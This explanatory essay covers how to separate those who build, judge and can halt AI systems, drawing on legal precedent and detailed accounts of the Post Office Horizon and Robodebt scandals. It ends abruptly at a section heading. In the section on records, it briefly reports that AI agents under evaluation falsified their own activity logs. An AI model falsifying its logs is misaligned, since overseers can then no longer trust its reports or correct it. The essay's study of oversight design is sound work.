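# Separating Developers, Adjudicators and Emergency Halt Powers in AI Oversight

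## Who builds, who judges and who can stop an AI system

AI oversight means checking artificial intelligence systems, settling disputes about them and halting them when they do harm. Hospitals, banks, carmakers and governments now rely on these systems, and each needs someone who can decide whether a disputed output was wrong and someone who can turn the system off. Often the organisation that built the system does both jobs, because it knows the system best and nobody has arranged for anyone else to do them. Lawyers and public administrators debated whether one body should hold such combined powers long before AI existed, and many of their arguments also apply to AI.

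*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the powers to build, check and stop an AI system. According to the paper, the companies that build the most capable AI models also make the decisions, while independent evaluators can examine and warn but cannot stop anything.

### A disputed triage tool

In a hypothetical case, a software company sells a hospital a triage tool, which ranks emergency patients by urgency. The tool puts a man with chest pain near the bottom of the list, and he waits five hours before a doctor finds that he has had a heart attack. He complains. A nurse in the same department has seen the tool rank several other patients with chest pain too low, and she wants the hospital to switch it off that night.

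The software company is the developer, the organisation that builds an AI or automated system. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people or tasks. A hospital that wrote its own tool would be both. The adjudicator is the person or body that decides a dispute about a system, whether over one of its decisions or over its safety. For the man's complaint, that could be the company's support desk, the hospital's complaints office, a regulator or a court. The halt authority is a named person or body with the power to order the system to stop. The nurse can only recommend a halt unless the hospital has given her that power.

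Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count someone as able to stop a system if that person can only recommend stopping, request a delay or publish concerns. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw a similar distinction from management research. They borrow a definition of control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", whereas oversight means watching what others do, with or without stepping in later. By these definitions, the man's appeal to a human reviewer is oversight because it repairs a judgment the tool has already made, while switching the tool off is control. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight meant to prevent harm also requires control. In the hospital, an alarm that flags a bad ranking prevents no harm if nobody can act on it.

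A stop button alone is not enough either. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) describes an accident at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Everyone there could see the hazard and had the authority to stop the machine. Perez concludes that stopping is an institutional practice, in which the law has to settle who may stop what, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk systems, but Perez finds that such requirements seldom specify who may use it and when. In the hospital, the nurse may have the best evidence available, but it cannot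 justify a halt if only the developer's statistics count.

### One complaint and the whole system

The complaint and the nurse's request come from the same fault but call for different decisions. The man wants to know whether one ranking was wrong and what the hospital owes him, and his medical notes may be enough to answer that. The decision on the nurse's request depends on how often the tool errs across all patients and on what would happen without it, since tired staff would then rank people by hand and make mistakes too.

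An adjudicator can therefore decide every complaint correctly and leave a dangerous tool running. Suppose the tool ranks 1,000 patients a week and puts ten of them dangerously low, and one of those ten complains. The adjudicator upholds the complaint and orders an apology, but never sees the other nine cases. Halting the tool over a single terrible case could also be a mistake, because one case does not show that the tool does worse than the staff it replaced, and a hasty halt could hurt people whom the tool would have ranked correctly.

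This is a reason to connect the two decisions, though not necessarily to give both to one body. The connection is a trigger, the evidence or event that permits or requires a halt. For instance, the hospital could set a rule in advance that its medical director must suspend the tool after three upheld complaints about chest pain in a month. Without such a rule, upheld complaints accumulate in an office that cannot act on them.

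### Four degrees of separation

An adjudicator or a halt authority can stand closer to the developer or further from it.

| Degree of separation | Who rules on the triage tool | What can still bend the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The same people | The engineers who wrote it | They would have to admit their own mistake |
| Separate units in one organisation | A safety team at the software company | The team and the engineers answer to one chief executive |
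| Separate organisations | A consultancy that the software company hires | The company picks the consultancy, pays it and chooses what it sees |
| Separate organisations with their own appointments, money and access to evidence | A regulator with a public budget and a legal right to the records | Scarce expertise, political pressure |

Legal separation alone does little to make an overseer independent. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the American energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, were different firms, but Enron paid Andersen millions and Andersen approved its accounts. They cite NASA, the US space agency, as a better standard, because a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts.

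One drawback of an outside supervisor, as the same paper acknowledges, is that it may depend on the company for information and expertise. A regulator could also be independent in every respect in the table and still have no authority to switch off the triage tool, in which case the company or the hospital would decide whether to halt it.

### Why the law keeps judges apart

The oldest reason for separation is the maxim that no one should judge their own cause. In *Federalist Papers* #10, James Madison argued that a judge's self-interest "would certainly bias his judgment" and might well corrupt his integrity. Madison thought the danger was at least as great for groups, which matters here because most developers are companies.

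Adrian Vermeule of Harvard Law School calls the maxim a "misleading half-truth" in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), because public law often makes institutions the judges of their own powers and, in Vermeule's view, sometimes should. The maxim therefore gives a reason against self-judgment but doesn't establish that this reason always outweighs others.

US federal law takes a middle course, separation between units in the terms of the table. Under 5 U.S.C. 554(d), part of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, except as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings. The employee who hears the evidence may not work under the investigators, and may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and a chance to take part. In *Grolier Incorporated v.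 Federal Trade Commission*, a federal appeals court described this as an internal separation meant to reduce the unfairness of giving one agency several roles.

The ban has wide exceptions. It does not cover applications for initial licences or the heads of the agency, who can approve a charge and later vote on it. The whole section also does not apply to proceedings that rest solely on inspections or tests. A future US agency that licensed triage tools for first use, or judged them only on test scores, would fall outside the rule unless Congress wrote a stricter one.

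### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once had one agency both promote and police a dangerous technology. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission to continue its weapons programme, encourage private nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

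The trouble showed in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design much less familiar than the water-cooled kind, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside experts reported that it had too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the commission was still considering the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. In August the commissioners voted three to one to grant a "conditional" permit, which required the company to settle the safety questions before it could operate the plant. One commissioner in the majority, Harold Vance, said that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety "might delay a very important program". When the governor of Michigan asked to read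 the experts' report, the commission refused.

Congress responded in 1957 by giving the expert panel a basis in statute and requiring it to publish its reports on licensing cases. It also made public hearings mandatory for reactor applications, but it did not split the agency. Congressional staff had advised against a split, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit enough qualified people.

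The split came in 1974, for mixed motives. Critics had long compared the commission to a fox guarding a henhouse, but in Walker's account, President Nixon asked for a new agency during an energy crisis, presumably to speed up licensing. The Senate Committee on Government Operations said the bill was meant to consolidate energy research and upgrade nuclear regulation. Congress found in the final statute (reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency) that separating licensing and regulation from the commission's other work was in the public interest. The two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025).

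Walker judges that developmental priorities were less likely to override safety decisions at the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This is plausible, though Walker was the commission's own historian. Even if it is correct, it does not mean that reactors became safe. In March 1979, four years after the split, mechanical failures and human errors melted about half of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

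### When one body may investigate and judge

The leading authority on the other side is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). A Wisconsin licensing board of practising physicians investigated whether Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions at a Milwaukee clinic, had practised under another name, let an unlicensed doctor perform abortions there and split fees. The board then announced that it would itself hold a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court blocked the hearing, reasoning that the board could not fairly judge charges that came out of its own investigation. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

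The Court held that combining investigation and judgment does not "without more" violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The justices presumed that officials act honestly and required the challenger to show an intolerable risk of bias. They compared the board to judges, who issue an arrest warrant on probable cause and may then preside at the same person's trial. Finding enough evidence for a charge is different from finding guilt, so the board could clear the doctor after hearing everything without implying that it had been wrong to investigate.

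The argument holds only if the adjudicator has no money at stake. The accused must also get a real chance to answer, as Dr. Larkin did. His lawyer attended the investigative hearings, and apart from the claim of bias, nobody disputed that the later hearing would be fully adversarial. The early findings must not prevent the adjudicator from considering later evidence fairly. In a footnote, the Court also distinguished cases in which the law requires review of an earlier decision, because someone other than the original decision-maker must conduct that review.

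A software company that reviews complaints about its own triage tool meets hardly any of these conditions. It earns money from the tool, has a product to defend, and need not give the patient a hearing. Constitutional due process binds governments but not most private companies, so *Withrow* does not make such a review unlawful, but it is a poor precedent for defending one. The case gives far more support to a public regulator that both investigates and judges AI companies. Even there, it settles only what the Constitution allows, which is a lower standard than good design. The Wisconsin board seems to have seen room for improvement, or at least for caution, because after the lower court's ruling it began to assign each investigation to one member and keep the others out of it.

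Redish and McCall (2018), in *Due Process Free Expression and the Administrative State*, call the decision "embarrassingly poorly reasoned". They think the modern administrative process is constitutionally highly dubious, and they blame the decision for why the problem is largely ignored.

### Four positions

People who accept that somebody must check AI systems still disagree about where to put the checker.

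Supporters of separate public bodies argue that an organisation that profits from a system, or has a mission to promote it, has a conflict of interest and will tend to resolve doubts in the system's favour, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1956. They want public bodies to hold the adjudication and halt powers, with public funding and a legal right to the evidence.

Others would keep the separation inside the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that some in the industry think companies should focus on getting the engineering right, with independent evaluators asking questions much as financial auditors do. On this view, the people who build the system have the knowledge needed for a good decision, and an outsider would arrive late and understand less.

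A third group would use independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state licenses to check AI systems against set outcomes. A scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly lists a version of this, called regulatory markets, among its options. Companies would buy oversight from private supervisors, which governments would license and supervise. Proponents hope to combine private expertise with public standards.

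The fourth position, which *Withrow* protects, is a combined agency that investigates, judges and orders remedies, with courts to correct it. Its defenders say one body can gather scarce expertise and act on what it learns. They can also quote the Supreme Court's warning, repeated in *Withrow*, that a strict ban on combined functions "would bring down too many procedures designed, and working well".

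### Records and the five questions

Under any of these arrangements, the adjudicator needs records to review. Proportional documentation means keeping more detailed records for systems that could do more harm. For software that sends appointment reminders, a page with its purpose and its owner's name may be enough. For the triage tool, the hospital would want test results for different groups of patients, a version history, each ranking with the notes it was based on, and a record of every time a nurse overruled the tool. The man cannot contest his ranking if nobody kept a record of it. But if the reminder software needed the same file, staff would soon fill in both without thinking.

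Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an organisation write a record of each consequential decision before it acts. The record shows who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and somebody later adds what happened. An outside supervisor reads the full record and the public reads a summary. The names of objectors stay with the supervisor so that junior staff can object safely. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that such a record only makes people answerable, and that accountability also requires consequences. It also matters who keeps the log, because, they note, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their own activity logs in July 2026.

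Five questions make it possible to compare systems as unlike as a post office's accounting software, a fleet of driverless taxis and a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time:

1. Who built the system?
2. Who judged disputes about it?
3. Who could stop it, and on what trigger?
4. What records existed, and who could read them?
5. Who could let it resume?

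Perez found no stop in roughly eighty per cent of 1,213 incidents of AI harm. The question of when a stopped system may resume is the easiest to forget. If the hospital switches off its triage tool, the developer will probably offer a corrected version within days, and somebody must decide whether it works. The conditions of return set out what the developer must show, and to whom, before the tool runs again. They might include independent validation, which is testing by people who did not build the system and do not gain from its use. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia, and none fully specified when a halted system may start again.

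## The Post Office Horizon cases: a system's owner and supplier judged its reliability

Horizon was conventional accounting software without AI. It comes first because judges and a public inquiry have examined it in great detail, and because the organisations that decided whether Horizon had faults also had the most to lose if it did.

Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu, the Japanese technology group, built and maintained the software, so Fujitsu was the developer and the Post Office the deployer. Sub-postmasters, mostly self-employed shopkeepers on a Post Office contract, ran the branches and entered each sale. If one of them disputed a figure, Post Office staff decided who was right. If the staff suspected a crime, the Post Office's own investigators questioned the sub-postmaster and its lawyers took the case to court. The Post Office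 needed no special power to do this, since anyone in England and Wales may start a private prosecution.

### From a shortfall to a conviction

At the end of each accounting period, branch staff counted their cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If a branch had taken £900 for stamps and paid out £400 in pensions, the till should have held £500 more than before. Anything less was a shortfall. Theft or a clerk's mistake could cause a shortfall, but Horizon could also record a transaction that never took place. The sub-postmaster then saw the same figure on the screen as if the money had gone missing.

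The High Court described an example in *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (2019). In October 2015 the sub-postmistress at Dalmellington in Scotland was transferring £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen did not move on when she pressed Enter, so she kept pressing it. Horizon recorded four transfers instead of one, and the smaller branch appeared to be £24,000 short. When Fujitsu searched for the same fault elsewhere, it found 112 occurrences in 88 branches over five years.

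A sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall could ring a helpline, but Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. To start the next accounting period, the sub-postmaster had to pay the money in or accept it as a debt. Some did neither and declared cash they did not have so that the branch could keep trading.

Josephine Hamilton, who ran the post office in a village shop in Hampshire, was one of those prosecuted. By her account, Horizon first showed about £2,000 missing, and the sum doubled while she followed the helpline's instructions. By 2006 the shortfall stood at about £36,000. A Post Office investigator reported finding no evidence of theft. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, then dropped the charge when she agreed to repay the money and plead guilty to fourteen counts of false accounting. Its lawyers would not accept a plea that blamed the computer. She pleaded guilty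 in November 2007.

In *Josephine Hamilton & Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal found that nobody had investigated whether Horizon's figures in Hamilton's case were right or proved that any money was missing. Her guilty plea did not prove a loss either, because the accounts she signed were false whether or not the £36,000 shortfall was real.

### What Fujitsu knew

Fujitsu kept a known error log, which described faults in Horizon and how support staff should handle them, and a much larger set of tickets on individual incidents. It also stored a record of the keystrokes at each branch. The Post Office could request that record, but had to pay extra for requests beyond a limit set in its contract. In many prosecutions it did not obtain the data. Sub-postmasters had no direct access to any of these records, and most defendants never learned that the error log existed.

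In autumn 2010, Fujitsu and Post Office staff met to discuss a fault that had affected about sixty branches. If a user cancelled at a certain point while closing an accounting period, a discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but stayed in the central accounts. According to the note of the meeting, telling branches about the fault could affect court cases where sub-postmasters disputed Horizon's data. One possible fix was for Fujitsu to write a new figure into an affected branch's account, but the staff recognised that this could raise questions about tampering.

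That October a jury in Guildford tried Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress from Surrey, for stealing about £74,000. Unlike most defendants, she was able to contest Horizon's reliability. She hired a computer expert and repeatedly asked for Fujitsu's records, but received only some of them. The prosecution called a Fujitsu engineer to vouch for the system. The jury heard about one earlier fault but not about the one staff had been discussing that autumn. It convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to fifteen months in prison.

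The engineer also gave evidence in other prosecutions. In July 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had known of faults he had not disclosed to the courts, and that the company should not use him as an expert again. People already convicted in Post Office prosecutions did not see this advice until their appeals were under way in 2020. The engineer told the public inquiry in 2024 that he had not understood the duties of an expert witness. Even if that is true, the arrangement was bad because the courts were relying on the supplier's own employee for an independent opinion of its product.

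### The presumption that computers work

English law made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. Courts presume a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had previously required prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that section in 1999 on the recommendation of the Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law. The repeal took effect in April 2000, while Horizon was still spreading through the branches, and the older common-law presumption applied instead.

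The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but it now had to show that Horizon was reliable only if the defendant first produced some evidence of a fault. People without access to the system are unlikely to have such evidence, as an article in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out. A member of the House of Lords called the result a "Catch-22" in a December 2024 debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2024). In the peer's paraphrase, the Post Office told sub-postmasters that it did not have to show them the evidence unless they could show what was wrong with it.

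Civil courts could put people in much the same position. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer and argued that the losses were an illusion created by the computer. In 2007 the judge held that Castleton had to show that the accounts were wrong because he had signed them. He could not, and the order to pay the Post Office's costs, about £321,000, bankrupted him.

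### The rulings, the Act and the inquiry

The error records finally came before a judge when 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, sued the Post Office together. The Post Office resisted handing over the error log, but the claimants obtained it, and an expert for each side studied the records. The experts agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 separate bugs had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts.

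On 16 December 2019, in the judgment that also covers Dalmellington, the High Court found that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". The second was better but still had many faults, and only the version introduced in 2017 was reasonably robust. Mr Justice Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. He compared the Post Office's position to maintaining that the earth is flat. He referred Fujitsu staff's evidence to earlier courts to the Director of Public Prosecutions because he was worried about what they had said.

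According to its own summary, the Court of Appeal then heard criminal appeals from 42 former sub-postmasters whom the Post Office had prosecuted between 2003 and 2013. On 23 April 2021 it quashed 39 of the convictions and upheld the other three, which it held had not depended on Horizon's figures. Solicitors Journal's *Going postal* explains that the court found that the defendants, even those who had pleaded guilty, could not have had a fair trial because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose properly. The court also held that bringing the prosecutions was an affront to its conscience. Middle Temple's *Abuse at the Post Office*, a commentary from one of the barristers' professional bodies, calls the extent of the disclosure failings "remarkable and very concerning".

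Appeals were slow, however, and by January 2024 the courts had overturned only about a hundred of more than 900 convictions. Parliament then took the very unusual step of quashing hundreds of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland as a group, without a court looking at each one. It did this through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which became law on 24 May 2024. Ministers accepted that this would clear some guilty people. Scotland passed its own Act soon afterwards.

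The Act does not cover cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions, which prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters over benefits fraud with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). It also does not cover convictions based on Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran from floppy disks. In March 2026, Lord Beamish, a longtime campaigner for sub-postmasters, told the Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, although it had earlier said that it held no information about the program (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). He also said that the company had spent more than £100 million of public money defending Horizon.

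The public inquiry, led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, began in September 2020. It held 226 days of hearings, heard 298 witnesses and reviewed over 270,000 documents, the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen reports in *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*. The first volume of the inquiry's report, published on 8 July 2025, covers the harm people suffered and their compensation. Sir Wyn found that the scandal may have led to at least 13 suicides, according to the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025). He also found that several senior figures at the company knew the original Horizon had bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". His recommendations included a standing public body to run compensation schemes for people wronged by public bodies, according to the inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation*.

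### Why independent courts still convicted

The judges and juries in these cases did not work for the Post Office or Fujitsu, yet hundreds of innocent people were convicted. The Horizon trials therefore look like evidence against the idea that separating the adjudicator from the developer prevents injustice.

Having someone else prosecute would probably not have been enough either. The Post Office could not prosecute cases itself in Scotland, where public prosecutors decided whether to prosecute, but Scottish courts also convicted people on Horizon evidence. The benefits department was also a separate prosecutor. All these prosecutors still depended on what the Post Office and Fujitsu told them about the system.

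The best comparison is between Misra's trial in 2010 and the High Court case nine years later. Both had an independent judge and experts on both sides, but in the second case the claimants' expert could search the error records, and the court reached the opposite view of Horizon. The comparison is imperfect, because the jury had to decide only whether one woman stole money, whereas the High Court judge spent months examining the whole system. Still, it suggests that an independent adjudicator needs independent access to the evidence, and that a right to challenge the system is of little use without that access.

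Getting that access was also expensive. The claimants needed an outside funder, and legal and funding costs took most of their £57.75 million settlement. Hamilton or Castleton could hardly have paid for such a case alone.

Even a criminal court that had seen all the evidence could only have acquitted Misra, not switched Horizon off. The same software would have gone on producing shortfalls in other branches, much as tribunal rulings for individuals failed to stop Australia's Robodebt scheme. The Post Office had the power to stop using Horizon, but no outside trigger required it to act. The company brought few prosecutions after the barrister's advice in 2013, but it kept using the software. Nobody outside the company had set conditions that Horizon evidence had to meet before prosecutors could rely on it again, such as an independent test of the software.

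### Reforming the presumption

The presumption was only part of the problem. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Post Office breached it. A company willing to withhold its error records might also have assured a court that its computer worked. National Technology News reported in *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* that when the government opened its consultation in January 2025, officials said changing the rule would not stop parties from misleading a court, though it could help defendants question the evidence.

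The consultation closed in April 2025, and peers were still asking for the result almost a year later. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69. Ministers had long answered such proposals by saying that almost all criminal cases involve some computer evidence, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, replied that if computer evidence is so pervasive, it cannot be allowed to "remain above the law" (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*).

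Chakrabarti's redrafted amendment, which the Lords debated on 10 March 2026, partly met the ministers' concern. In the text that Parallel Parliament reproduces, courts could admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Before admitting any other computer evidence, the court would have to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Horizon's figures in Misra's trial would have needed this extra proof, but a text message that both sides accept would not. This looks better than the old section 69 because it concentrates effort on disputed evidence. Lord Arbuthnot, another veteran of the sub-postmasters' campaign, added that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He observed that these requirements had not brought criminal justice in those countries to a halt.

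Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. Arbuthnot was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt but said her plan would keep the "absurdity" of presuming that computer evidence is reliable.

Progress since then has been modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee approved draft amendments on computer evidence and hearsay, and ministers were to consult the peers who had spoken in the debate. But the committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not change the part on hearsay and left the presumption in place. Most of those rules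 took effect on 5 October 2026.

Officials and campaigners both expect AI to make the issue more pressing. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) notes that the ministry wants any reform to be future-proof because AI use is growing. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from a law reform charity, cites AI and deepfakes as reasons for admissibility tests. In the March debate, Kidron asked how people could contest an error without proper access to the system that produced it.

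The *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because criminal justice bodies now use systems whose outputs are probabilities. Its examples include biometric tools that identify suspects and generative AI that writes witness statements. Horizon's balance was either right or wrong, but a face-matching system can work as its developer intended and still sometimes pick out the wrong person. To weigh a match, a court would need to know how often the system errs on images like the one in the case, and the developer may be the only party with the test results.

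## Robodebt: tribunal rulings that did not stop the scheme

Courts convicted innocent sub-postmasters partly because they never saw Horizon's error records. In Australia, by contrast, tribunal members who reviewed debts from Robodebt, an automated welfare scheme, were ruling by March 2017 that its method could not prove a debt. The government still kept using the method until November 2019.

Robodebt, as the scheme is popularly known, tried to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink service, conceived and ran the scheme, so it was both developer and deployer. A second ministry, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for the policy and law behind the payments. The technology was simple, and Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*,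 calls it little more than the automation of an existing data-matching process without the human investigators. Terry Carney, an emeritus law professor who sat on the tribunal for almost forty years, is not a neutral witness, because the department ignored his rulings.

Most of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Its overview, which appears in full in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), traced the scheme to a proposal that officials sent to two ministers in February 2015. The proposal warned that the law would have to change. Weeks later, the version for Cabinet claimed that no new law was necessary and did not mention averaging, the scheme's central step. The government adopted the scheme that May, in a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

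### How averaging produced a debt

Before Robodebt, the department used tax office data only as a lead. Each year its staff reviewed about 20,000 files with large discrepancies, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department used the data as the evidence. It sent people a letter telling them to go online and explain why an employer's figure differed from the income they had declared. If they did not answer, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period, often the whole year. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 of these letters a week.

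This step, income averaging, conflicted with the law because benefits depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the other 13. The software divides the annual total of $26,000 by 26 and treats the person as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight.

Suppose also that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. The person claims only while out of work and correctly receives $500 each time. At an averaged income of $1,000, the benefit would have been only $50, so the software calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 over the 13 fortnights. The department usually added a 10 per cent penalty, which brings the bill to $6,435 for a person who declared everything honestly and owes nothing. Averaging is reliable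 only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and the departments already held data showing that many recipients did not.

The letters were supposed to catch such errors by giving people a chance to correct the figures, but in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the commission concluded that the department should have expected 60 per cent of its planned reviews to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. By late January 2017 the online system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through it. Many could not find the payslips they needed to prove the software wrong. The department asked about income from up to five years earlier, though its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

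### From the letter to the tribunal

Deanna Amato found out about her debt when the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709, as InnovationAus reported. Centrelink had sent its letters to an old address. When she did not reply, it averaged her income and claimed she owed $2,754, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019).

People who wanted to contest such a debt first had to go through two reviews inside the department. The original decision-maker looked at the case again, though no statute required this step, and then another employee, called an authorised review officer, reviewed it. After both reviews, they could apply to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed welfare decisions for free. The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated, so people had little idea what to challenge. Carney adds that the department sometimes refused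 or delayed the formal decision people needed before applying to the tribunal.

Carney calculates that only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, so even a tribunal that decided every case correctly would have corrected only about 400 debts.

At the tribunal's first tier, a member heard each case in private and decided it afresh. Carney issued the first of his five rulings against the scheme on 8 March 2017. He held that recipients did not have to produce payslips to disprove a debt, and that averaging lacked both sufficient evidence and "simple mathematics", according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). Other members reached similar conclusions, and the government appealed none of these rulings. Carney counts around 210 first-tier rulings against the scheme. Bill Shorten, a minister in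 the next government, told Parliament that the commission had found 424, according to a transcript in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Shorten's figure includes cases where averaging accounted for only part of the debt, which may explain the difference.

### Why the rulings stayed in their files

A tribunal member could replace the department's decision in one case but could not order the department to change its method for everyone else. So the department did what the member directed, usually by looking for other evidence of that person's income, and kept averaging other people's incomes.

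Social security law required the head of the Department of Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions when applying policy. The Department of Human Services had also agreed with Social Services to refer any ruling that involved a significant error of law or was likely to attract media attention. In the Royal Commission's view, the averaging cases met that test and Human Services should have referred them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran Human Services' internal reviews, told the commission she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

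The department also had a reason not to appeal. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, but an appeal would have gone to its second tier, where the hearing and ruling would have been public. Carney told the commission that in his long experience the department appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy. This time it accepted each loss, which kept the scheme's legal weakness out of public view. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that this "shielded" the Department of Social Services from adverse publicity.

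In 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In 2017, after a public outcry, the department obtained a new internal opinion that averaging was permissible "as a last resort", though the opinion cited no statute or case. A tribunal ruling in 2018 led officials to seek advice from an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. The firm's draft advice, which arrived that August, was that the department could not use averaging in this way. Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it, and the scheme ran for another fifteen months.

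### Who could have stopped it

Ministers could have ended Robodebt at any time. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of reports of people with plainly wrong debts, and welfare groups wrote to the government to explain the averaging error. The commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, knew that the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices, including some based on averaging. It concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then, but ministers defended it in the media.

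Senior officials could at least have suspended averaging. The commission thought the Clayton Utz draft should have led them to do so, or to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, straight away. But they were under intense pressure to deliver savings, which depended on averaging without human checks.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could recommend changes but could not order a halt. When the Ombudsman opened an investigation in 2017, Social Services supplied the favourable legal opinion and left out the 2014 warning. When pressed for earlier advice, it handed over the warning with a false account of how the scheme had since changed. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised technical faults but accepted that the system raised accurate debts on the available information, and did not question whether averaging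 was lawful. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, so the investigation made Robodebt harder to stop. The Ombudsman was deceived but also too cautious, since the favourable opinion was weak on its face.

The Federal Court could declare averaging unlawful, but only if somebody brought a case and kept it going. A recipient named Masterton brought one in early 2019. Government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish her debt. The department recalculated her debt to nil in the hope of ending the case, when it could have defended averaging and obtained a ruling. It also agreed to seek the Solicitor-General's opinion, which came in September and went against averaging. That month Centrelink wiped the debt of another recipient, Amato, but her case went ahead.

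On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged tax data. Eight days later the Federal Court made its orders in *Amato v Commonwealth*, with both sides' agreement. Justice Davies found no probative material to support the debt, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. The government also conceded that it had acted unlawfully in adding the penalty and taking the tax refund.

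The court therefore never ordered the scheme to stop. The government stopped it when it expected a public ruling against the scheme, and it had sought the Solicitor-General's decisive advice only because Masterton had sued. The government could have brought averaging back only by asking Parliament to change the basis of people's entitlements retrospectively.

### What the delay cost

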